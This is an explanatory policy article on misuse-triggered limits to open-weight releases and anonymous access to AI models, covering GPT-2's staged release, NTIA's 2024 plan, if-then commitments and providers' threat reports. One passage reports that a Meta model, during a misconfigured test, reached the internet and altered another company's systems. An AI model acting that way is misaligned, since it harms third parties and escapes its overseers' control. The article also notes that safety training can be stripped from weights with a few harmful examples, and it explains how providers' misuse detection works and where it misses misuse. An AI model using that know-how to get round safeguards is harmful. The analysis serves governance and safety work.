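# Restricting Open-Weight Releases and Anonymous Access to AI Models When Measured Misuse Reaches a Threshold

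## Open-weight models, anonymous use and restrictions that wait for evidence

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model, often called a closed model, is one whose developer keeps the parameters private and lets people use it only through a service such as a website or an app. People disagree about how freely available either kind should be, because a model that helps programmers find flaws in their own software can also help criminals find flaws in other people's. Under some policies, capable models stay freely available until observed misuse reaches a set threshold, which triggers a restriction on either publishing parameters or using hosted models anonymously.

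### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's parameters, usually called its weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set them by training the model, which means running huge quantities of examples through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the files costs almost nothing.

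The developer of a hosted model can record requests, suspend accounts or replace the model. It can do none of this once users run their own copies of the weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, observed in 2024 that a developer who releases weights can no longer control or see what users do with them. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a file down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could remove it. Bengio and colleagues judge that takedowns meaningfully hinder casual misusers but do little to stop motivated ones.

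Safeguards, the measures that make a model or service refuse, detect or block harmful use, mostly do not survive the release of a model's weights. Some are filters that a service applies to requests and answers, and these stay on the developer's servers. The developer trains others into the weights, so that the model itself declines to help with, say, a weapon. These are included in the released files, but a user can remove them with further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough to do this. One skilled person can then pass the altered copy, called a derivative, to any number of people who could not have made it. If the developer later corrects a flaw, users do not have to install the correction.

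### Why people want open weights all the same

The same loss of control produces much of what users value. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without any outside company seeing its records or how it uses the model. Local models can also work offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who identify cassava diseases by photographing the leaves, even where there is no mobile coverage, because the model runs on their phones.

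Open weights also benefit research. Scientists who study the inner workings of models often need the weights, since a service returns only answers, and outsiders with a copy can test a developer's safety claims. Firms and universities that could never pay for training can build on a finished model, for instance by adapting it to a minority language, and this puts downward pressure on prices. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance made this appeal to US lawmakers in December 2026 and gave lower costs as one reason. Security teams can also adapt a model and run it on their own systems without depending on a handful of providers.

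Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues think they may well do so when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. In harder cases, they say the answer depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

### From internal use to free download

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lays them out as a gradient, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. The table below condenses the two and shows what a provider can see and what the developer can still change at each level.

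| Level of access | What an outside user gets | Who can observe the use | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | The developer | Everything |
| Vetted access | An account or a copy, after checks on identity and purpose | The provider, if the user has an account; nobody, if the user has a copy | Accounts, but not copies |
| Hosted access | Answers through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with limited further training | The provider sees the account and its activity | Safeguards, usage limits, accounts and the model itself |
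| Open weights | A full working copy | No provider, if the user owns the hardware | Later releases only |
| Fully open release | The copy, plus training data and code | As above | Later releases only |

Solaiman rightly separates the choice to admit only selected users from the technical means of access. A developer can vet people and then either give them accounts or hand them the files. It can close an account that is abused, but vetting is a weak safeguard for files, because researchers share them with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this. Hosting a model before publishing its weights also carries the risk that the weights will leak early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

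Anonymous access means using a model without any provider having checked the user's real identity. A company that hosts a model may log every request from an account but know nothing about its owner beyond an email address. If the account keeps asking for help with break-ins, the company can notice and close it, but the owner may return the next day under another name. Even a checked identity is imperfect evidence of who is typing because, as Solaiman points out, users share their credentials.

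Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware is anonymous in a stronger sense, since there is no account and no log. Users of the largest models are somewhat less anonymous. Few people own machines that can run these models, so users tend to rent computing power from a company that at least has a record of them as customers. Other companies offer open-weight models as a hosted service and can see user accounts just as a developer would, but a user who objects to being watched can leave and use the same model elsewhere. Identity checks on hosted services therefore address only part of what people mean by anonymous use.

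### Misuse triggers and capability triggers

Conditional restrictions differ in what triggers them. A misuse trigger is based on observed harmful use, while a capability trigger is based on what a model can do in tests, whether or not anyone has misused it.

Suppose a company has a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Under a capability trigger, the company might have to test the model on ten mock networks and keep the weights private if it gets into more than five. The model gets into eight, so the company withholds the weights, although nobody has suffered a break-in. Under a misuse trigger, the company may publish the weights, but an agency counts real intrusions in which the attackers used the model, and at the twentieth it bars the company from releasing the weights of the next version. The capability trigger may hold back a model that hardly anyone would have abused,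 while the misuse trigger takes effect only after twenty intrusions and depends on investigators being able to tell which model the attackers used.

The timing of a release matters more for weights than for most products, because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot recall weights it has already published. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. It limits what a misuse trigger can do. If the imaginary company had kept its model on a hosted service, it could have responded to the twentieth intrusion by closing accounts, tightening filters or requiring identification from that model's users. With the weights in circulation, the rule restricts only the successor, and the intruders keep the tool they have. NTIA described the same difficulty, noting that facts that would justify restricting a model's weights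 might emerge only after its release.

Withholding a model for a year deprives its would-be users of a year of benefits. It also adds little safety if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, because misusers can use that one instead. Still, a developer that decides it has been too cautious can release the model at any time, but it cannot undo a release it regrets.

### GPT-2, an early trial

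The best-known early attempt to let evidence of misuse guide a release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text and came in four sizes. OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released a model of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. In this approach, called staged release, the developer widens access step by step and makes a decision before each step.

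Between the steps, OpenAI staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They sorted potential misusers by skill, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups. Most of the people they found discussing misuse had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They found no significant move from discussion to action. They acknowledged that the most capable groups are the hardest to observe, so the search was least likely to detect the misuse that would have mattered most.

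The plan contained a loose misuse trigger. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that it expected to release the largest model within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It did not say how many incidents would be enough or what would count as one. It is also unclear how much a delay could have achieved by then. OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

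In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not be aware of all threats. It also had evidence from researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. A strict capability trigger might have stopped the release, but OpenAI gave weight to how little the full model added to the version already in circulation. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the earlier version. This is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

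Opinions of the exercise were mixed at the time. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had released its own text generator in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but doubted that the fanfare was warranted.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The US government adopted a wait-and-see position in July 2024, when NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open weights for risks and leaving the weights of existing systems unrestricted. Many of the most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and the DeepSeek and Qwen series, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight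 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months on hacking and related skills.

In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. The plan exempts American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). But people familiar with the plan said a model that makes a leap in capability could still face review later, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report by China's state news agency.

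DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has long published its weights, has a stricter rule. On 3 December 2026 it posted a summary of its policy on when it would stop publishing them. The company had removed the document from its website by the next day, but 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the contents from copies that readers had saved. DeepSeek would test each model without the protections of a hosted service and grade it in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model could be released after routine checks. One that equals or beats the best open-weight model, but falls short of the overall frontier, would first need an analysis of whether it comes near any unacceptable outcome. DeepSeek would withhold the weights of a frontier model unless that analysis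 showed an ample margin of safety.

All the grades use capability as the trigger, and none of them counts actual misuse. The standard also shifts over time, so a model that would need the extra analysis today could pass as routine a few months later, once somebody else has published a stronger one.

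## The parts of a conditional rule

A complete conditional restriction has six parts. The first two are an indicator, which is the quantity being monitored, and a threshold at which the restriction takes effect. The third is an observation period, because twenty break-ins in a month call for a different reaction than twenty in ten years. The fourth is someone with the authority to declare that the indicator has reached the threshold. The last two are the response and the conditions for ending it.

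The rule of the imaginary agency that acted at the twentieth intrusion had only four of these parts. It had no observation period, so the count could only rise, and any popular model would reach twenty if used long enough. It also had no condition for lifting the restriction, so the company would have to withhold its next version even after other developers had published stronger models. Real proposals tend to omit the same two parts.

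### NTIA's plan of 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. The resulting study, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA therefore proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act if it crossed them.

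To collect evidence, officials would keep a file on each risk, including unlikely ones. Each file would contain one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy the materials for a weapon. NTIA particularly wanted leading indicators, which change before any harm occurs. One was the ability of the best closed models, since open-weight models tend to catch up with them. NTIA wanted independent or government audits of closed models, which would be compulsory where the law allowed.

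In the second step, officials would estimate what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. By Raschka's and Barry's estimates, the runway in 2026 is three to seven months, depending on the skill. In that time, an agency would have to test the closed model, decide that the capability is dangerous and bring a restriction into force.

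NTIA also warned against thresholds that rest on a single number. The 2023 order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. This excluded Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA instead listed ten factors for officials to consider, including training data, test results and the number of users, but said their relative importance would depend on the situation.

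The third step was to act if a model's marginal risks substantially outweighed its marginal benefits. At the extreme, the government could stop a developer from offering a model to the public in any form. A milder measure would keep the weights private but allow hosted access. NTIA thought either measure would burden developers heavily and should require significant evidence. It also wanted officials to consider whether they could reduce the harm more effectively elsewhere, for instance by controlling laboratory materials or improving filters for fraudulent emails.

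NTIA's *Appendix* examines one risk, that AI models enable more people to build a weapon. The two indicators are how much training a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help and where that person could get the materials. Each indicator has four levels, and the table lists the options for every combination. In the table, "models" means restricting open weights and access to certain kinds of closed models. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on services that let customers train a closed model further, on biological data for example.

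| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
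| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the agency should consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 combinations. It is the only option in two of them, where people with little training could build the weapon and the law already controls the materials tightly.

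NTIA offered the grid as an example of how to reason and left real thresholds to specialists in each risk. Still, every cell depends on what a model would enable someone to do, not on whether anybody has tried. In this example, the wait-and-see position that people remember NTIA taking meant waiting for a capability. The plan also gave no observation period or condition for lifting a restriction, and it did not examine in detail which legal powers an agency could use.

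### What later US policy kept

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the plan the Trump administration published that July, encourages open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to release them. It gives NTIA the new task of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Its other recommendations for open models concern computing power and research, and none sets a risk indicator or a threshold. NTIA had argued in 2024 that an early ban would cut off evidence the government needed. The new plan kept the freedom to publish but dropped the monitoring that NTIA had wanted alongside it.

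The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reintroduced thresholds. In it, President Trump told several agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says explicitly that it does not create a compulsory licence for publishing a model.

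The order covers actual misuse in a separate part, where Trump asks the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That part isn't connected to the one under which capable models may be reviewed, so no number of crimes leads to a restriction on the model used.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot judge its exemption for American open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that any reason to supervise the safety of closed models applies equally to open ones. One of MacCarthy's examples is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model. A contractor set up a security test wrongly, and during the test the model reached the internet and altered another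 company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption would spare that version from a review designed for closed models, even though Meta can switch off a closed model but cannot recall published weights.

### If-then commitments

Another form of conditional rule is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not. One attraction is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon get protections soon, and those who doubt that it will ever arrive expect the commitment to require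 little more than some tests.

In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person, through coaching, a substantial chance (for instance, above 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person probably has a college education and about six months and $50,000 to spend, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model crosses the tripwire may offer it only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them, so it cannot publish them.

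Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed this tripwire, so developers use easier substitutes, such as exam questions or laboratory work with a harmless microbe. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by requiring the protections once the tests suggest the capability is near.

Under an if-then commitment, the restriction lifts once the protections work. This condition is demanding for open weights, because the release would have to wait for protections that survive modification. Karnofsky also describes an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model.

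Karnofsky sees a case for a rule against openly releasing any model past the tripwire, but does not fully endorse one. Some risks might justify tighter controls on hosted models but not giving up the benefits of public weights. Karnofsky would rather people argue about where to set the tripwires than about whether open models are good or bad.

In the primer, Karnofsky also makes a concession that supports misuse triggers. Where harm builds up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to notice and react than to commit in advance. Fraud is a plausible example. Few people could have predicted every way criminals would use a model to cheat victims, but officials would learn from a hundred reported cases which methods matter.

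### Access that depends on a record of incidents

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), written for the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, gives incidents a formal role. The proposal sorts AI systems into three tiers. The lowest tier, for learning, contains systems of deliberately limited ability, which people may use anonymously and whose weights can be public. The middle tier serves research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. In the top tier, only vetted organisations get access, every use is recorded, and the weights stay private.

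An independent body would rate each system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, which Toh and Jain write as

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A developer could therefore not get a powerful autonomous system into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching aid.

Incident history belongs to the fourth scale. The assessor would consider it together with tests for dangerous capabilities, the quality of the records on the system's use, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to remove them through further training. A system that meets its tier's requirements gets the broadest access the tier permits, while one that falls short gets the narrowest, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies the missing evidence. A record of misuse could therefore end anonymous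 access to a system even if its capabilities had not changed.

Toh and Jain do not define an incident, say how many would be too many, or say how long one stays on a system's record. A developer cannot undo an incident the way it can repeat a failed test, so it is unclear how a system could recover its standing. It is also unclear whether misuse of a derivative counts against the original, or whether the trouble with Muse Spark 1.1 would count against version 1.2. The lowest tier does not require tracing users, so investigators would find incidents there hardest to connect to a model, and a model might have a clean record only because nobody was tracking its use.

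### Which parts remain blank

The table compares the four schemes. For NTIA it uses the weapon example, and for Karnofsky the tripwire just described.

| Part | NTIA | Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment | Toh and Jain | White House order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Training and materials needed to build a weapon | Ability to coach a non-expert | Four scales, including incident history | Score on a classified hacking test |
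| Threshold | Sample grid only | Substantial chance of success, for instance above 10% | Three tiers, but no incident count | For the agencies to determine |
| Observation period | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Decision-maker | The agency responsible for the risk | The developer at first, later perhaps a regulator | An independent evaluation body | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Response | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Protect the model or delay it | Narrower access or a higher tier | Voluntary early access for the government |
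| Condition for lifting | Blank | Protections work, or the escape clause applies | Developer supplies evidence; blank for past incidents | Blank |

Schemes based on capability understandably leave the observation period blank, since a test gives its result the day it is run. The omission matters much more in a scheme that counts incidents, but Toh and Jain also leave the period blank.

A rule may specify a response that a company cannot carry out. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts that when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners' access to two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic shut the models off worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality.

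Most rules now in force depend on a model's capability or a proxy for it. Toh and Jain note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability. DeepSeek's release tiers are also based on tests. Today, the consequences of observed misuse fall on users. A provider may close an account, or a prosecutor may charge its owner. None of these rules restricts a release when incidents reach a stated number. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 came closer, but it also set no number.

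### An illustration: three incidents in a quarter

In this hypothetical example, an agency bars a developer from publishing the weights of its next model after three or more confirmed severe incidents in a calendar quarter. Incidents happen independently of one another, at a steady average of one a quarter, and the agency detects them all.

The number of incidents in a quarter then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

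P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

If incidents average one per quarter, the chance of having none in a quarter is 36.8%, of having exactly one is also 36.8%, and of having two is 18.4%, which leaves about 8% for three or more. A rule with a threshold of three would therefore have a 1 − 0.92^4, or about 28%, chance of being triggered at least once in four quarters. If the agency chose that threshold because it considered an average of one tolerable, a developer with that average would face a ban in more than one year in four purely by chance.

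If the true average is instead four incidents a quarter, but the agency has only a 25% chance of detecting each one, it still sees one a quarter on average, with the same random variation, so the rule fires exactly as often as before. The agency could not use its figures to tell which case it was in, although the second involves four times as much misuse.

| True average per quarter | Share detected | Average detected | Quarters in which the rule fires | Years in which it fires at least once |
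|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | A quarter | 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | Half | 2 | 32% | 79% |
| 4 | All | 4 | 76% | More than 99% |

A threshold means little unless the agency knows what share of incidents it detects. If that share rises from a quarter to a half, the rule takes effect four times as often even though misuse hasn't changed. A developer that supplies the figures therefore has a reason not to look too hard for misuse. The agency could try to correct for missed incidents by dividing the count by the detection rate, but it would need a good estimate of that rate. If the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, three detected incidents could mean anywhere from six to thirty actual ones.

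A longer observation period would make the rule less likely to trigger by chance, but it would not improve the detection of incidents. A threshold of twelve incidents in a year allows the same average rate as three in a quarter. If incidents truly average one a quarter and all are detected, the count would reach twelve by chance in only about 0.1% of years. However, the agency might wait most of a year before responding to a real surge.

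A criminal group that finds a working method will probably use it again, so real incidents can arrive in clusters and reach three in a quarter more often than the formula predicts. The agency would also have to decide whether one group's campaign against fifty companies counts as one incident or fifty, which could matter more than whether the threshold is three or four.

### Acting after harm or on weak evidence

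The main objection to a misuse trigger is that, even if the agency counts misuse accurately, the restrictions take effect only after people have been harmed, and they cannot recall open weights that have already been released. Even a threshold of one incident is too high when the harm is a deadly epidemic.

Defenders of waiting reply that earlier restrictions would have drawbacks and would rest on weak evidence. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of the 2024 study, lists several drawbacks. Restrictions would make it harder for outsiders to examine advanced models and could slow research into making them safe. Talent and investment might move to countries with looser rules, and if those countries kept publishing weights, the danger would remain. A badly chosen threshold could miss the harm altogether. People were already producing sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with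 open-weight models too small to fall under the 2023 order.

This reply is persuasive for harms that are frequent and limited, because early cases provide evidence and a later restriction can still prevent many more. It is weak for rare catastrophes, where the absence of recorded cases is poor evidence of safety and the first case may be the one the rule was meant to prevent. A capability trigger suits such harms better, even though its tests are imperfect.

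Anthony Barrett, in a comment that NTIA quotes, proposed that developers start with controlled access and release the weights only if no substantial harm emerges "over a sufficient time period". The condition still concerns observed harm, but the developer can respond while it controls the model. Barrett's comment does not specify how long is sufficient. That depends on how well the provider can detect misuse, because six months without observed misuse is reassuring only if the provider would have noticed any that occurred.

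## Counting misuse on services the developer runs

A company that hosts a model is best placed to notice misuse because every request passes through its servers. But the largest US providers' published reports lack the information needed for a misuse threshold.

### How a provider finds misuse

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so providers first search them with software. A classifier is a model trained to estimate how likely a text or image is to belong to some category, such as requests for malicious code. The provider flags everything that scores above a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms. For known images of child abuse, providers can use a more exact method called hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of confirmed material. Anthropic (2026) uses hash matching on its own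 services, along with a classifier for images whose fingerprints are not yet on any list.

A single conversation often doesn't show whether someone is misusing a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes North Korean hackers who asked Gemini, Google's model, about job roles and salaries at defence companies as they prepared to pose as recruiters. A real recruiter could have asked the same questions. Providers therefore also look for patterns across an account's history and links between accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users of several accounts who drafted emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the script used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours.

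Human investigators then try to find out who is behind the accounts and what they have done. Some investigations start with outside tips. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, which the company found after hearing from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenaries. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who was producing fake grassroots tweets in batches of 50.

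When investigators confirm misuse, the provider can warn the user or close the account. It may also share its findings with the authorities and other companies, and adjust its classifiers to recognise the same behaviour. A provider sometimes sees an operation while it is still being planned, well before a social media site could. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe influence operations once they go live, and has to rely on public evidence after that. In Mali, a consultant used Anthropic's model Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account ended the engineering help but did not stop the surveillance.

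### What Anthropic's threat report covers

Anthropic's latest threat report, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. The people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos-class models.

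The chapter on cyber operations names six groups, and the one on influence operations describes nine cases. One French-speaking activist, working alone with Claude, targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and got into at least 14 of them. Anthropic describes what the attackers took, how they divided the work between themselves and the model, and often where the model refused to help.

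Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, and that they are not typical of misuse. The cyber and influence chapters do not give the number of cases left out, the number of users or an estimate of undetected misuse, so a reader cannot tell why Fable and Mythos are almost absent. Anthropic cites Mythos's additional safeguards, but these models may also have had fewer users, or their misusers may have been harder to find.

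Even a complete list of misuse would need a rule about what to count. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories. That could count as one case, one person, 29 accounts or at least 1,800 pieces of disinformation. Anthropic also grouped four people who wrote for different Russian state media outlets into one case.

The dates are also ambiguous, because the report is organised by when Anthropic disrupted an operation, which may be long after the misuse. It covers false claims about Moldova's president that circulated before an election in September 2025, more than two months before the reporting period began. A rule that counted incidents per quarter would have to specify whether to use the date of the harm or the date of discovery. If it used the date of discovery, a month in which investigators found many operations would look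 like a rise in misuse.

Anthropic's severity ratings for influence operations are closer to what a threshold requires. The company uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for content confined to one community on one platform, to category six. Of the eight operations it rated, one was in category one, three in category two, three in category three, and one, the radio station, in category four. An agency could count only operations in category four or above, which would keep a batch of ignored tweets from counting as much as a national broadcast. But the company assigning the ratings would be the one whose releases could be restricted.

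### How OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI also publishes selected cases at irregular intervals. Its February 2026 report contains seven case studies. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two clusters of accounts, and in August its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a single campaign. In October, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more, one Russian and one Iranian. The drop from seven cases per report to one or two reflects how OpenAI packages its findings and does not measure how much misuse there was.

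OpenAI believes that a romance scam run from Cambodia was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. It warns that such fragmentary evidence makes it difficult to compare scams reliably. A threshold based on money lost or people harmed would depend partly on figures from the criminals themselves.

Two of its cases also show that misuse is hard to define. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If refused requests count as misuse, stronger safeguards will not reduce the total, but leaving them out omits people who have plainly shown what they intend to do. The Russian operation in the October report used ChatGPT for some tasks, including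 forging leaked documents, but Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of what its fake research centre published was original work by local employees. OpenAI believes they did not know who they were working for. A rule would have to specify how large a part a model must play in an operation before the operation counts toward that model's total.

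Google's reports appear more regularly. The February 2026 edition covers the last quarter of 2025 and consists mainly of selected cases involving government-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia. It also reports more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning ability. The choice of unit therefore matters a great deal, because one such campaign would dominate any measure based on prompts.

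Later editions draw on a wider range of evidence. The May 2026 edition combines activity on Gemini with Google Threat Intelligence Group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. The latest, published on 16 November, covers misuse of both Gemini and tools from outside Google. This breadth is useful to defenders, who care about what attackers can do with any model, but it is a drawback for a trigger tied to one company's model, because a count of the cases would not measure Gemini misuse alone.

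| Publication | Kind of evidence | Interval | Could an outsider run a threshold on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threat report of September 2026 | Selected cases | Irregular | No: the selection rule and the share detected are unknown |
| OpenAI, reports of February to October 2026 | Selected cases, from one to seven at a time | Irregular | No, for the same reasons |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Selected cases and one count of prompts | Roughly quarterly | No; later editions also mix in other companies' tools |
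| Anthropic, account bans | A count | Half-yearly | Mechanically yes, but bans are a poor measure of harm |

### An illustration: most flags are wrong

Counting the conversations that a provider's classifiers flag would be worse than relying on selected cases, though an agency might ask for that count if the cases are too few. The invented figures below show why.

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a hosted model in a month and 1,000 of them are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 malicious conversations and 99,999 harmless ones, and the share of flags that are correct is

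950 / (950 + 99,999) ≈ 0.94%.

Although the classifier is accurate by most standards, nearly all its flags are wrong. Harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

The total number of flags therefore barely changes when misuse does. In the table, misuse doubles in the second row. In the third row, misuse stays the same, but the classifier flags harmless text slightly more often.

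| Situation | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 950 | 99,999 | 100,949 |
| Misuse doubles | 1,900 | 99,998 | 101,898 |
| False-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12% | 950 | 119,999 | 120,949 |

Doubling misuse adds less than 1% to the total, while a small change in the software adds 20%. An agency that tracked the total would mostly see changes that the provider's engineers made to their settings.

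Counting flags by account identifies misuse much more reliably than judging single conversations. Suppose the same 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts with ten conversations each, and that 100 of those accounts are wholly malicious. If the classifier's errors are independent, nearly all 100 malicious accounts will get at least two flags. Each innocent account has about a 0.0045% chance of getting that many, so about 450 of them will. That leaves about 550 accounts, few enough for human investigators to review, and about 18% of them would be malicious.

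But real errors are not independent. A security researcher who tests software for flaws may trigger the same classifier every working day, so repeated flags will pick out many innocent specialists along with the criminals. Someone has to examine the accounts to tell them apart. Raw flags and investigated cases can differ by a factor of thousands on the same service, because flags include large numbers of harmless conversations and published investigations leave out misuse that nobody had time to pursue or thought worth describing.

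### A provider that looks harder finds more

Confirmed cases are a better indicator than flags, but their number depends on staffing. In the example, investigators who checked 5,000 randomly chosen flags could expect to confirm 47 malicious conversations. If they checked 50,000, they could expect about 470. If two companies had identical models and identical misuse, but one employed ten times as many investigators, a rule that restricted any company with more than 400 confirmed cases would restrict only the one that investigated more.

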